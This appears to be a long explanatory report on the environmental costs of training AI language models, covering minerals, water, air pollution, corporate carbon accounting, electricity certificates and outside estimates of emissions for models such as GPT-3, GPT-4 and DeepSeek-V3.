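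The heatsink, a block that draws heat away from the chip, is 98% copper and accounts for about 80% of the mineral depletion from making the card. The circuit board, which contains gold, adds 14%. Measuring the metals directly instead of using generic industry data raised the mineral depletion estimate by a third but changed the carbon estimate only modestly.

The study covers the GPU card but not the server, network or building, so the hardware's total impacts must be larger than the study's figures. Its GPT-4 results also depend on an unofficial estimate of 57 million GPU-hours. The percentages attributed to manufacture and electricity are less sensitive to that estimate, because more GPU-hours raise both. They depend more on the assumed three-year lifetime. With a one-year lifetime, the impacts that come mainly from manufacturing roughly tripled.

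Of the large developers covered here, only Mistral includes minerals in a disclosure about its own model. It puts the resource depletion from one 400-token answer at 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent, according to waterlens. This unit expresses the use of different minerals as an amount of antimony, weighted by each mineral's scarcity.

The GPT-4 assessment also suggests that the estimate of the water used to make Olmo 3's hardware may be much too low. That estimate is 40 kilolitres, or 0.25% of the project's water. In the GPT-4 assessment, electricity caused 86% of the water impact, which leaves about 14% for the other stages. The gap is wide, but the two shares are not directly comparable, because Falk and colleagues used a European method that weights water by local scarcity and they found an error in the data on disposal.

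### Air pollution

Power plants that burn coal or gas emit nitrogen oxides, and coal plants also emit sulphur dioxide and fine particles. These pollutants cause asthma, heart disease and early deaths. Unlike carbon dioxide, they do most of their harm within the region where they are released, so a total in tonnes is of limited use without a location.

The best-known estimate of air pollution from training comes from Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Unpaid Toll*. They calculated that training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 can produce as much air pollution as more than 10,000 round trips by car between Los Angeles and New York. They started from the electricity such a run would need and estimated the pollution from the power plants supplying it. They then used a US Environmental Protection Agency model of how pollution spreads and affects people to estimate the cost to public health.

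The comparison would give fewer car trips if it were based on carbon dioxide instead of air pollution. A typical American car emits about 400 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, so the 11,390 tonnes that Meta reports for Llama 3.1 equal roughly 5,000 of these trips. Catalytic converters in modern cars remove most of the nitrogen oxides but none of the carbon dioxide, so a power plant can compare worse with cars on air pollution than on carbon.

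Meta's model card doesn't name the data centres, so Han and colleagues had to consider possible locations, and their estimate would be lower for a region with a cleaner grid. Regional averages also don't show which plants raised their output for a particular run. The comparison with cars measures the amount of pollution, not the harm, and exhaust at street level in a city reaches more people than the same amount from a tall chimney in open country.

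Falk and colleagues estimate the fine-particle pollution from training. They measure it by the number of people whose yearly share of a safe global limit the training would use up, which is 2,884 for GPT-4 and nearly 100 for BLOOM. By this estimate, BLOOM's training was almost twice as polluting per GPU-hour as GPT-4's, which is surprising because BLOOM was trained in France, which burns little coal. The electricity data for France and Iowa came from different sources, and this may have distorted the comparison. The figures are therefore more useful for showing that particle pollution can be estimated than for judging which run was cleaner.

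The missing data matter more when a data centre uses its own gas turbines, because an estimate based on the local grid would be based on the wrong power source. xAI runs its own data centres with turbines, according to waterlens. Two turbines can emit the same carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour but very different amounts of nitrogen oxides, depending on how they burn the gas and whether they have equipment to clean the exhaust. To estimate the effect on people nearby, outsiders would need to know how much fuel the turbines burned during training, what pollution controls they had and where they were located.

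Electricity certificates don't apply to these turbines. Their emissions count as scope 1 emissions for the company that runs them, which may not be the AI developer.

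## What do company-wide climate reports reveal about training?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta publish yearly company-wide totals for electricity use, emissions and water use. These totals combine training with search, video, online shopping, offices and the machines that answer users' requests. None of the four companies separates AI from its other computing, or training models from running them. Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who is trying to work out AI's emissions indirectly, says in Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) that most or all of the industry's reports have no line for AI. Amazon doesn't even give separate emissions for its cloud business, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*.

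The sustainability website of Google cites its energy figure for a Gemini prompt, but that leaves out training.

### What the four companies report

The table gives the latest figures, which the companies released between June and November 2026. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
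| Electricity | 43.6 TWh | 37.0 TWh | Not given | About 24.9 TWh |
| Scope 2, location-based | 15.1 million t | 12.0 million t | 21.8 million t | About 8.2 million t |
| Scope 2, market-based | 2.8 million t | 2.7 million t | About 4.0 million t | Close to zero (1,358 t in 2024) |
| Scope 3 | 15.9 million t | 18.2 million t | About 61 million t | About 11.8 million t |
| Water consumed on site | 41.1 million m³ | 8.2 million m³ | Efficiency figure | About 3.0 million m³ |

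The emissions and water figures for Google cover its parent company, Alphabet, and come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. Google's electricity total comes from New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. Microsoft's figures come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026*. Amazon reports total emissions of 80.85 million tonnes and the share from each scope, and gives its location-based figure in a separate assurance document.

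Meta's values are approximate. They combine the 2021 and 2024 data in Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) with growth rates from Clancy's *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (2026) and Harder's *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (2026).

Amazon discloses the least of the four, according to Alex de Vries-Gao, who told Axios that the company does not say how much electricity it uses. Its location-based emissions allow a rough estimate: at Google's average of about 347 grams per kilowatt-hour, 21.8 million tonnes would correspond to about 63 TWh.

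Even these totals depend on what each company counts. Microsoft reports 21.1 million tonnes under the GHG Protocol's rules and 20.3 million under its own criteria, which credit purchases such as low-carbon aviation fuel. Google's full scope 3 figure is 15.9 million tonnes, but for its climate targets it uses 11.6 million, which excludes some food and other purchases, according to ESG Dive.

Accountants check some of these figures, though less thoroughly than in an audit. Deloitte's review of Microsoft's data covers only the latest year, so the growth rates depend partly on earlier figures that the review does not cover.

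### How much of the total could be training?

The training runs Meta has disclosed are tiny compared with its total electricity use. At the chips' rated power, training the Llama 3.1 models took 27,510 MWh, or 0.15% of the 18.4 TWh Meta used in 2024. Ten times that amount, to allow for experiments and the equipment around the chips, would be 1.5%. Meta's electricity use also grew by 3.1 TWh that year, more than 100 times what the Llama 3.1 runs used.

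Training may be a large part of Meta's computing, because the company also trains models it doesn't release and systems that choose posts and advertisements. But its published totals are far too broad to confirm or rule out any plausible footprint for a language model.

Harder reports that emissions rose by 45% at Meta, 25% at Microsoft, 18% at Google and 16% at Amazon. Sustainability leaders at Amazon, Google and Microsoft named AI data centres as the main cause, according to Clancy. They did not say how much of the new capacity was for training.

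Much of the growth is in scope 3, which includes the manufacture of servers and the construction of data centres. Microsoft's emissions from capital goods, which cover such long-lived purchases, rose by 44% to 9.0 million tonnes. That is equal to three-quarters of its location-based emissions from electricity, whereas hardware manufacture made up only 4% of the Olmo 3 total.

The two shares measure different things, because companies don't spread manufacturing emissions over the equipment's life in their accounts, and Microsoft is buying equipment much faster than it wears out. Microsoft's figure also includes buildings, which the Olmo estimate leaves out. The underlying data are often weak. Google gets supplier data for only about 7% of its capital-goods emissions and estimates much of the rest from product models or spending.

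Company reports are more useful for training when they give data for individual sites. Meta's 2024 data list the electricity and location-based emissions of each large data centre, so readers can calculate the carbon intensity at each one. The model card for Llama 4 implies about 5,166 MWh for pretraining but does not name the data centres. The same electricity would have caused very different emissions at different sites:

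| Location | Carbon intensity | Emissions from 5,166 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Luleå, Sweden | 11 g/kWh | 58 t |
| Prineville, Oregon | 288 g/kWh | 1,489 t |
| Meta's average | 324 g/kWh | 1,673 t |
| Altoona, Iowa | 420 g/kWh | 2,172 t |

Meta's stated 1,999 tonnes is within this range but 19% above the result using the company's own average. If the card named the site, readers could replace the unexplained carbon intensity with one from Meta's own accounts. Microsoft has also begun to publish electricity and water use for individual data-centre locations, which de Vries-Gao called a significant improvement.

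### Water in the company reports

Google consumed about 0.94 litres of water on site per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2025, Microsoft 0.22 and Meta about 0.12. These averages include offices and hide large differences between sites. Google does not publish a company-wide water-efficiency figure because it thinks a global average obscures how the company responds to local conditions. That is a reasonable objection to comparing companies, but it is also a reason for developers to publish figures for each site where they train models.

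Where companies draw their water matters too. Almost half of Microsoft's water consumption was in areas with high or extremely high water stress. Meta's direct water consumption fell by 4% overall in 2025 but rose by 24% in highly water-stressed regions.

Harder reports that the water power plants consumed to generate Meta's electricity rose by 37% in 2025, which implies a total of about 99 million cubic metres. That is about 33 times the water Meta consumed directly, up from 23 times in 2024.

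Clean-power contracts can shrink the reported water figure as well. For 2024, Meta reports that generating the electricity it bought used 72.2 million cubic metres of water, or 5.1 million if it counts the wind and solar farms it has contracts with instead of the power plants on the grid. It calls the difference of 67.1 million "avoided". The local power plants did not necessarily use less water, so readers need the higher figure to judge the demand on supplies near a data centre.

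### Why the two Scope 2 figures differ

The gap arises because the market-based method replaces the grid's average emission rate with the rate for the electricity a company contracts to buy, which is zero for wind and solar power. This lowered the 2024 emissions figure for Meta's data centres from 5.86 million tonnes to 135 tonnes.

Amazon, Google and Meta say they match 100% of their electricity with clean or renewable power, and Microsoft reports a "direct renewable" share of 100%. Their market-based emissions still range from almost nothing at Meta to about 4 million tonnes at Amazon. Google and Microsoft include the renewable part of the ordinary grid mix in their percentages. Google also calculates its percentage globally, so extra contracts in one region can make up for a shortage in another, but under the scope 2 rules a certificate normally counts only in its own market.

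Google's contracts cut its scope 2 emissions by 93% in North America but by only 16% in Asia and the Pacific. That region accounts for 15% of Google's location-based emissions and 67% of its market-based emissions.

A company's market-based emissions can also change sharply when it buys different certificates. In February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying short-term certificates sold separately from the power itself, most of which came from existing plants. Its electricity use rose by 24% over the financial year and its location-based emissions by 21%, but its market-based emissions rose more than tenfold, from 259,000 tonnes to 2.7 million.

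ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* notes that Microsoft attributed the rise to both data-centre growth and the certificate decision without saying how much each contributed. The split can be estimated roughly by assuming that contracts had covered the same share of scope 2 emissions as the year before. The market-based figure would then have been about 313,000 tonnes, and the certificate decision would account for 2.4 million tonnes, or more than half of the rise in Microsoft's total emissions.

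### What a zero on a model card means

A market-based figure of zero doesn't reveal how much electricity training used. A developer could double the length of a run, buy twice as many certificates and still report zero.

The market-based figure can also change even if the training stays the same. For example, if a run in one of Microsoft's Asian data centres had location-based emissions of 1,000 tonnes, the regional ratio between the two methods would put its market-based emissions at 93 tonnes in the year to June 2024 and 652 tonnes the following year. A run in North America with the same location-based emissions would have had market-based emissions below one tonne in both years.

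Developers whose contracts cover only part of the company's electricity can also choose how to apply them. They can use the company's average emissions rate for each model, as Google did for its Gemini prompt, or assign the certificates to a particular training run and report zero for it. The scope 2 rules don't prevent the second approach. Meta's zero for Llama 4 is consistent with its company-wide figures, since its contracts covered almost all of its electricity.

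Google's electricity contracts affect the emissions figures for its individual products. Its market-based average emission rate was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and about 65 in 2025, while its location-based average stayed near 346. If a Gemini prompt used the same amount of electricity in both years, its market-based emissions from that electricity would have been almost a third lower in 2025.

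### Do the contracts make electricity cleaner?

Corporate power purchases can help get new plants built, particularly when a company promises to buy power from a plant that doesn't exist yet. The promise gives the plant's developer a predictable income, which makes it easier to borrow the money to build. Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt, says in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that the company signed agreements for over 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025. Amazon counts 712 projects with a combined capacity of 42 gigawatts.

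The location-based method gives companies no direct credit for financing new clean power plants. If Meta pays for a new solar farm, its location-based emissions fall only as much as the farm lowers the average emissions rate of the whole grid, and every other customer on that grid benefits equally. A developer that has financed new plants therefore has a fair reason to report a market-based figure as well.

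The case is much weaker for certificates from old plants, which would probably have generated the same power anyway. S&P Global (2026) notes that such purchases have long drawn criticism. Microsoft gives a similar reason for pausing its purchases of "non-additional" certificates, which did not bring new power to the grid. It says in *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) that the change will have more long-term benefits. The pause raised Microsoft's reported emissions, even though the money may now do more to reduce actual emissions.

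Outsiders often can't tell which kind of purchase is behind a figure. *Disclose a Transition Plan for Data Center Energy Use* (2025), a memo to Meta's shareholders, criticizes the company for not breaking down its certificates since 2022. Investors therefore don't know whether the purchases lead to new capacity, or whether that capacity produces power where and when it is needed.

Much of the contracted capacity was also not yet running. Harder reports that less than half of Meta's 30 gigawatts was generating electricity in November 2026. About half of Microsoft's was still in planning, according to S&P Global. The unfinished projects may well reduce emissions later, but they didn't supply electricity for the models the two companies trained in 2025.

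### The proposed change to hourly matching

The GHG Protocol's proposal to match certificates with consumption hour by hour would address part of this problem. Pretraining draws fairly steady power day and night for weeks, so a developer that now relies on solar certificates would need other clean power at night, such as wind, nuclear or stored power.

Google has already started using granular certificates, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. These certificates record the hour and place in which electricity was generated (S&P Global, 2026).

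Google's data suggest how much the rule could matter. Google matches 100% of its annual electricity use with renewable energy purchases, but by its stricter hourly measure, only 66% of its electricity was carbon-free in 2024. ESG Dive reports that this share hardly changed in 2025. If the remaining 34% had emitted at Google's average grid intensity, the total would be about 5.1 million tonnes, almost twice its market-based figure. The true amount would probably be higher, because the remaining electricity came from fossil-fuel plants.

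The hourly share also varies by site. Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, runs on 86% clean electricity, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

The final revised standard is planned for the end of 2028, and for now companies are reporting under the 2015 guidance.

Companies that buy a lot of power have a strong interest in the outcome. GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom* reports that a group of Amazon employees accused the company of pressing the GHG Protocol and another standards body to adopt weaker rules. The accusation comes from critics of Amazon, but the choice of method does matter to the company, whose figure is 4 million tonnes under one method and nearly 22 million under another.

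Even a strict final rule might not apply to model cards, so a developer could still publish an annual market-based figure for a single model unless another rule prevented it.

### Developers that rent their computing

OpenAI and Anthropic train mostly in data centres that belong to other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Raimonde and Maxwell found no emissions total or sustainability report from either developer as of August 2026. Marketplace wrote on 16 November, days after the first deadline under a California reporting law, that neither had released a carbon report until then.

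Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to report their environmental footprints. Anthropic hired a sustainability specialist from Salesforce and is using Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, to measure its company-wide footprint. OpenAI has set up a sustainability steering committee and advertised for a head of environmental and social reporting. These steps should produce company totals, but neither has promised figures for training.

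Going public has not made AI developers' climate impact much clearer. *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reports that investors were raising environmental, social and governance risks shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (Worland, 2026) reports that the company relies on gas for its coming data centres and says little about the effect on the climate. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, revised its listing document to name water scarcity as a business risk, but Raimonde and Maxwell report that it did not address emissions or other climate risks.

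How a developer classifies its training emissions depends on what it rents and who controls the equipment.

| Arrangement | In the developer's accounts | In the landlord's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the data centre and buys grid power | Scope 2 | – |
| Developer rents space and runs its own servers | Scope 2 for the servers; scope 2 or 3 for cooling | Usually scope 3 for the tenant's servers |
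| Developer rents servers from a cloud company that uses grid power | Scope 3 | Scope 2 |
| Developer rents servers at a site whose owner runs gas turbines | Scope 3 | Scope 1 |

Large companies don't agree on the second case. Google counts its servers in rented buildings under scope 2, but puts the electricity for cooling and other overhead there under scope 3. Meta moved the same kind of overhead from scope 3 to scope 2 in its 2023 accounts. (A methodology section in Meta's 2024 data still lists it under scope 3.)

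The third and fourth cases matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic. Raimonde and Maxwell point out that both companies could classify emissions from rented data centres as scope 3, which would keep most of their footprint out of a report that covers only scopes 1 and 2. California had planned to require scope 3 figures from 2027, but a federal appeals court ruled against that requirement in November 2026.

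Emissions from rented computing still appear in the cloud provider's accounts, but they aren't broken down by customer. Amazon mentions Anthropic and OpenAI as customers in a passage about efficient chips, but gives no electricity or emissions figure for either. Readers can be fairly sure that Amazon's total includes emissions from some of their computing, but can't tell how much.

A developer that did publish scope 3 emissions could still report very little for training. It would probably ask its landlords for data, and a landlord could supply a market-based figure, which could be low because of certificates the landlord had bought. Google, for example, uses market-based figures from its hardware suppliers where they are available. At the average ratio for Microsoft's North American operations, training that caused 10,000 tonnes of emissions by the location-based method would come to about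 2 tonnes by the market-based one.

Adding up the companies' reports can count the same tonne of emissions twice, because it can appear in both a cloud company's scope 2 and a developer's scope 3. To calculate a training footprint, the developer needs a record of how much electricity its own training jobs used and where.

### Colossus and the limits of a grid average

SpaceX's Colossus data centres near Memphis show why location alone may not be enough. Gas turbines power them, and according to Raimonde and Maxwell some of the turbines lacked clean-air permits in August 2026. Anthropic rents computing capacity there. The campaign group Climate Power puts the price at $1.25 billion a month in *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026).

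An outsider who knew only that a model was trained near Memphis would probably estimate its emissions by multiplying its electricity use by a regional or national average emissions rate, although the turbines there burn only gas.

A hypothetical training run that uses 10,000 MWh shows the rough size of the error. At 0.385 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the American average that Meta's researchers once used, the run would emit 3,850 tonnes. Burning natural gas releases about 0.18 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a turbine that turns a third of the heat into electricity emits about 0.54 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the run would emit 5,400 tonnes, or 40% more, not counting methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines. The real difference depends on the turbines' efficiency and how much power the site takes from the grid.

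Treating the site as an ordinary grid customer could cause a larger error in a market-based account. With certificates for 10,000 MWh, the calculation would give zero emissions. But certificates don't reduce the turbines' scope 1 emissions, and Anthropic's scope 3 should include its full share of those emissions.

To work out that share, Anthropic would need to know how much of the site's electricity its rented machines used, and how much of that went to training rather than answering requests. It can't work out this split from the rent it pays. If Anthropic starts running its own gas-powered data centres, those emissions would move into its scope 1 or 2, and its reported operational emissions could jump even if it trained no more than before.

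Grid averages can also mislead when a utility builds gas plants for one customer. Harder reports that the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, totalling more than 5,200 megawatts, to serve Meta's data centres. If the units feed the public grid, the location-based method will spread their emissions across every customer in the region, and emissions from training a Meta model there will be calculated using only the regional average.

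## Can outsiders work out the figures that developers withhold?

Outsiders can often work out the rough scale of a training run's footprint, but seldom much more. Their estimates depend on which facts the developer has published, and one missing fact can make an estimate badly wrong, as happened with the best-known figure in the field, which was 88 times too high.

### The "five cars" estimate

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from training several language models. They ran each model for up to a day on their own GPUs, logged the power, and scaled the result up using developers' published training times. They applied a PUE of 1.58, the global average, and the average carbon intensity of US electricity. They estimated that training the larger version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language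 models, emitted 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Strubell and colleagues also estimated the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used the search to find an improved design called the Evolved Transformer. The estimate was 284 tonnes, about five times what an average car emits over its life, including fuel. Their table listed the search separately from the training of one model, which they estimated at 87 kilograms.

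Most readers missed the distinction. Luccioni and colleagues trace the confusion to a widely shared tweet in which one of the paper's authors showed the table. Media outlets including MIT Technology Review and Forbes then covered the paper, and people came to treat "five cars" as the footprint of training any AI model. In April 2025, the team examined 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that nine still repeated the figure.

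Two years after the original paper, Google corrected the estimate with internal data. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes. Their team included the researchers who had run it.

| Step in the correction | Reduction | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 284 t |
| The search used a smaller model and an eighth of the data per step | 18.7 times | 15.2 t |
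| Google's own chips, data centre and local grid | About 5 times | 3.2 t |

Most of the error came from assuming that the search had trained full-size models. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the details needed for an accurate estimate were scattered across Google's paper on the search.

Strubell and colleagues had come close to the right answer. Their results also list the search as 32,623 hours on Google's TPU chips, almost exactly the number Google later confirmed. They left the emissions for that line blank because Google had not published how much power the chips drew. Google has since reported an average of 208 watts, which gives emissions of about 4.6 tonnes when combined with the PUE and carbon intensity that Strubell and colleagues used.

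Google was right about both the size of the search and how often developers need one. One search serves a whole type of problem, so its emissions shouldn't be counted in full for every model that uses the result. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer cut emissions by 48.5 tonnes when Google trained a chatbot called Meena, 15 times what the search had emitted. The saving is hypothetical because it depends on what Google would have trained otherwise.

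Strubell and colleagues were right that development can take far more computing than a single training run. The logs of one of their own projects, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences, showed 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. These took about 240,000 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for training the model once. Patterson and colleagues accept that the final run doesn't reflect the total footprint, but they had no comparable records for Google's models. They offer only one example, a project in which exploration took about as much computing as the final training. For Olmo 3, development took 4.6 times as much computing as the final training.

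The "five cars" figure of 284 tonnes is now far too low for large models. Luccioni and colleagues point out that Google's 1,247.61 tonnes for Gemma 2 is more than four times as much, and Meta's 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3.1 is 40 times as much, or about 200 cars. The "five cars" figure is still much too high for the many small models that people train every day.

### GPT-3, with the developer's help

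Patterson and colleagues also published figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020. They put its training at 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes. OpenAI supplied most of the inputs, and the calculation has three steps:

- 3.14 × 10²³ calculations ÷ 24.6 trillion per second on each chip = 3.55 million GPU-hours
- 3.55 million GPU-hours × 330 watts × a PUE of 1.10 = 1,287 MWh
- 1,287 MWh × 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour = 552 tonnes

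OpenAI had already published the number of calculations, but the speed came from a private message to Google's team. The chips, Nvidia V100s, can reach 125 trillion calculations per second, so they ran at about a fifth of their peak. An outsider who assumed the peak speed would have estimated about 250 MWh.

The energy figure is fairly reliable, though the power figure of 330 watts may be a little low. Google's team says it includes memory, fans and ordinary processors, yet it is only 10% above the rating of the chip alone.

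The emissions figure is weaker, because the team used the US average instead of the carbon intensity at the Microsoft data centre where OpenAI trained the model. Carbon intensity at the four Google sites in the same study ranged from 0.201 kilograms per kilowatt-hour in North Carolina to 0.545 in Taiwan. At those rates, GPT-3's training would have emitted between 259 and 701 tonnes.

Patterson and colleagues also tested two public calculators that estimate emissions from the type of chip, the running time and the region. One calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times the team's own figures, and the other's were 0.91 to 2.42 times. So an outsider who knows the chip and the running time can still be wrong by a factor of two.

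### DeepSeek-V3, from GPU-hours alone

The Chinese company DeepSeek published no energy or emissions figure for DeepSeek-V3, but it published the GPU-hours used to train it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek used Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China.

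*Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* estimates the footprint from those hours. It assumes an average of 350 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.1, which gives 1,074 MWh. At 0.51 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the average for Chinese electricity, emissions come to 548 tonnes.

For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues logged an average of about 628 watts per chip in the final runs, and they multiplied chip power by 2.088 to cover servers, networks and cooling. With these values, the same GPU-hours come to about 3,660 MWh and 1,870 tonnes, 3.4 times the earlier estimate. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

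| Assumptions | Energy | Emissions at 0.51 kg/kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 350 watts per chip, PUE of 1.1 | 1,074 MWh | 548 t |
| 628 watts per chip | 1,927 MWh | 983 t |
| Other computing equipment added (1.74 times) | 3,354 MWh | 1,710 t |
| PUE of 1.2 | 3,658 MWh | 1,866 t |

Chip power and the equipment around the chips contribute about equally to the gap, and the PUE hardly matters. Leaving out the equipment makes an estimate incomplete, since DeepSeek's chips must have sat in networked servers.

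The right value for chip power is less certain. The paper justifies its 350 watts by DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design. That isn't a good reason, because using fewer parameters for each token reduces the number of calculations, which the GPU-hours already reflect, and doesn't mean that the chips are half idle. (The paper also gives the H800's rated power as 350 watts in one place and 700 in another.) But mixture-of-experts models exchange a lot of data between chips, and the H800 has slower connections than the H100, so DeepSeek's chips may well have spent more time waiting for data than Olmo 3's and averaged less than 628 watts.

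The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a range of 301 to 984 tonnes. The higher estimate of 1,870 tonnes is almost twice the top of that range because the analysis varies chip power, PUE and carbon intensity but does not add the missing equipment.

Location could matter even more, and DeepSeek didn't say where it trained the model. Using 3,660 MWh would produce emissions of 366 tonnes on a hydropower grid (at 0.1 kilograms per kilowatt-hour) and 2,196 tonnes on a coal-heavy one (at 0.6).

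All of these estimates cover only the official training run. DeepSeek states that its hours exclude earlier research and ablation experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. If total computing was 1.5 to 5.6 times that of the final run, as it was for OLMo and Olmo 3, the emissions would be about 2,800 to 10,500 tonnes on average Chinese electricity, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether its ratio was in that range.

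### GPT-4 and later closed models

For most commercial models, outsiders first have to estimate the GPU-hours. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* does this using Epoch AI's database of 897 notable models. For 131 of them, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by the length of training. For another 103, they divided the estimated number of calculations by the chip's peak speed and assumed that the chips ran at 27% of that peak. They couldn't make an estimate for the other three-quarters, often because they didn't know which chip was used. The database lists the chip for only 30% of models.

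The 27% is an average, so it can mislead for a single model. Because GPT-3's chips reached only about 20% of their peak, the method would have underestimated its GPU-hours by about 27%. The study's main finding is that the energy used to train models grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Errors of this size matter less for that finding because the largest models now use thousands of times more energy than those of a decade ago. The researchers acknowledge that their totals also leave out development.

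Estimates for a closed model can vary widely, as they do for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without stating its size or how much computing was used to train it. The table's first row comes from the study of rising impacts, and the other three come from the paper that made the DeepSeek estimate.

| Method for GPT-4 | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million GPU-hours at rated power, with servers, a PUE of 1.2 and average US electricity | 32.8 GWh | About 15,000 t, including 3,300 t for hardware |
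| 25,000 GPUs for 100 days at 400 watts, with a PUE of 1.2 and 0.4 kg/kWh | 28.8 GWh | 11,520 t |
| The same GPUs at 60–100% of that power, with 0.1–0.445 kg/kWh | 15.8–28.8 GWh | 1,584–12,816 t |
| An energy estimate credited to the International Energy Agency, with 0.1–0.445 kg/kWh | 42.4 GWh | 4,240–18,870 t |

The energy estimates differ by less than a factor of three, but the emissions estimates differ by a factor of 12. Most of the spread in emissions comes from different assumptions about the electricity supply.

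The agreement on energy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Running 25,000 GPUs for 95 days takes exactly 57 million GPU-hours, so the first two rows probably go back to the same unofficial account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4. If that account was wrong, so are the estimates based on it. Both papers compare their results with the same 2023 blog post, and one takes its number of GPUs from that post. One paper also cites Patterson and colleagues to support a range for GPT-4, although their study came out two years before the model.

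Estimates for newer models rely on even less disclosed information. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's assumptions about the number of GPUs and the length of the run give 86 to 396 million GPU-hours. If the GPUs were H100s that used as much power as Olmo 3's, with the same overhead, the run took between 113 and 519 gigawatt-hours. With average US electricity, emissions would be roughly 42,000 to 192,000 tonnes. The true range is probably narrower, because a run on more GPUs would normally take fewer days. Even so, the low end is almost four times Meta's figure for all three Llama 3.1 models.

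Estimates that assume average US electricity may be too low. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) estimated that 403 very large American data centres got almost 60% of their electricity from fossil fuels. The carbon intensity of their electricity overall was about 560 grams per kilowatt-hour, 52% above the national average of 369. If GPT-4's training used electricity with that carbon intensity, the first row's electricity emissions would rise from 12,200 tonnes to about 18,400.

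By contrast, the location-based figures in Google's, Meta's and Microsoft's own reports imply averages of about 325 to 350 grams, slightly below the national one. Those averages include data centres in other countries, and Guidi and colleagues also cover other operators, so both results may be right. But an outsider who doesn't know the site has no good way to choose between 325 and 560 grams.

Newer tools don't fill this gap. CLEER, released in September 2026, estimates the footprint of using AI models and doesn't cover training.

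### Estimates for whole companies

In late 2026, several campaigners and analysts tried another approach, estimating emissions from the data centres that AI companies plan to use. Anthropic attracted much of the attention because it was about to go public.

The largest estimate is in Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a case study by a donation-funded group that tracks the fossil-fuel plants built for data centres. The group added up Anthropic's computing commitments, looked at how the sites would get their power, and concluded that the company could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. For comparison, Google's electricity caused 15.1 million tonnes of location-based emissions in 2025.

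That total would require about 59 terawatt-hours of electricity if gas turbines supplied all of it, at the 0.54 kilograms per kilowatt-hour used earlier for Colossus, or about 87 at the US average. Data centres would have to draw 7 to 10 gigawatts around the clock. The estimate is therefore a forecast that assumes Anthropic's suppliers build the capacity on time and the company keeps it busy. Delays, idle machines or cleaner power would lower it.

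*State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026) covers the whole industry. Joshi, a climate and energy analyst who is openly critical of the AI boom, published his data along with the briefing, including a separate extract on Anthropic. He finds that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation, but this is uncertain because companies don't separate AI from their other computing.

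The advocacy group Climate Power ranks companies by air pollution instead of carbon. According to its tracker, Anthropic now causes more air pollution than xAI and SpaceX. The group also cites reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in additional gas infrastructure. The ranking depends partly on how the tracker treats rented sites, since the turbines near Memphis could count towards Anthropic as the tenant, SpaceX as the landlord, or both.

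These groups have a cause to promote and released their estimates when investors were paying attention, which is a reason to check their inputs. But the companies have published no totals that would contradict them. Site-based estimates also have an advantage over a national average, because planning documents and permits can show which power plants will supply a data centre.

But like the companies' own reports, these estimates don't separate training from use. Suppose that half of the 32 million tonnes came from research and training, and that final runs accounted for 10–23% of that half, the share of spending Epoch AI estimated for three other developers. All of Anthropic's final runs in 2028 would then emit 1.6 to 3.7 million tonnes. The first assumption is a guess, and the second applies a share of spending to emissions, so the result is only an illustration.

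### Which missing facts matter most

The cases above show how much each unknown can change an estimate. The last column divides the highest plausible value by the lowest.

| Missing fact | Range | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the training run | 0.1 to 0.6 kg/kWh | 6 |
| Development compute | Left out, or counted as for Olmo 3 | 5.6 |
| GPU-hours of the final run | 86 to 396 million for GPT-4.5 | 4.6 |
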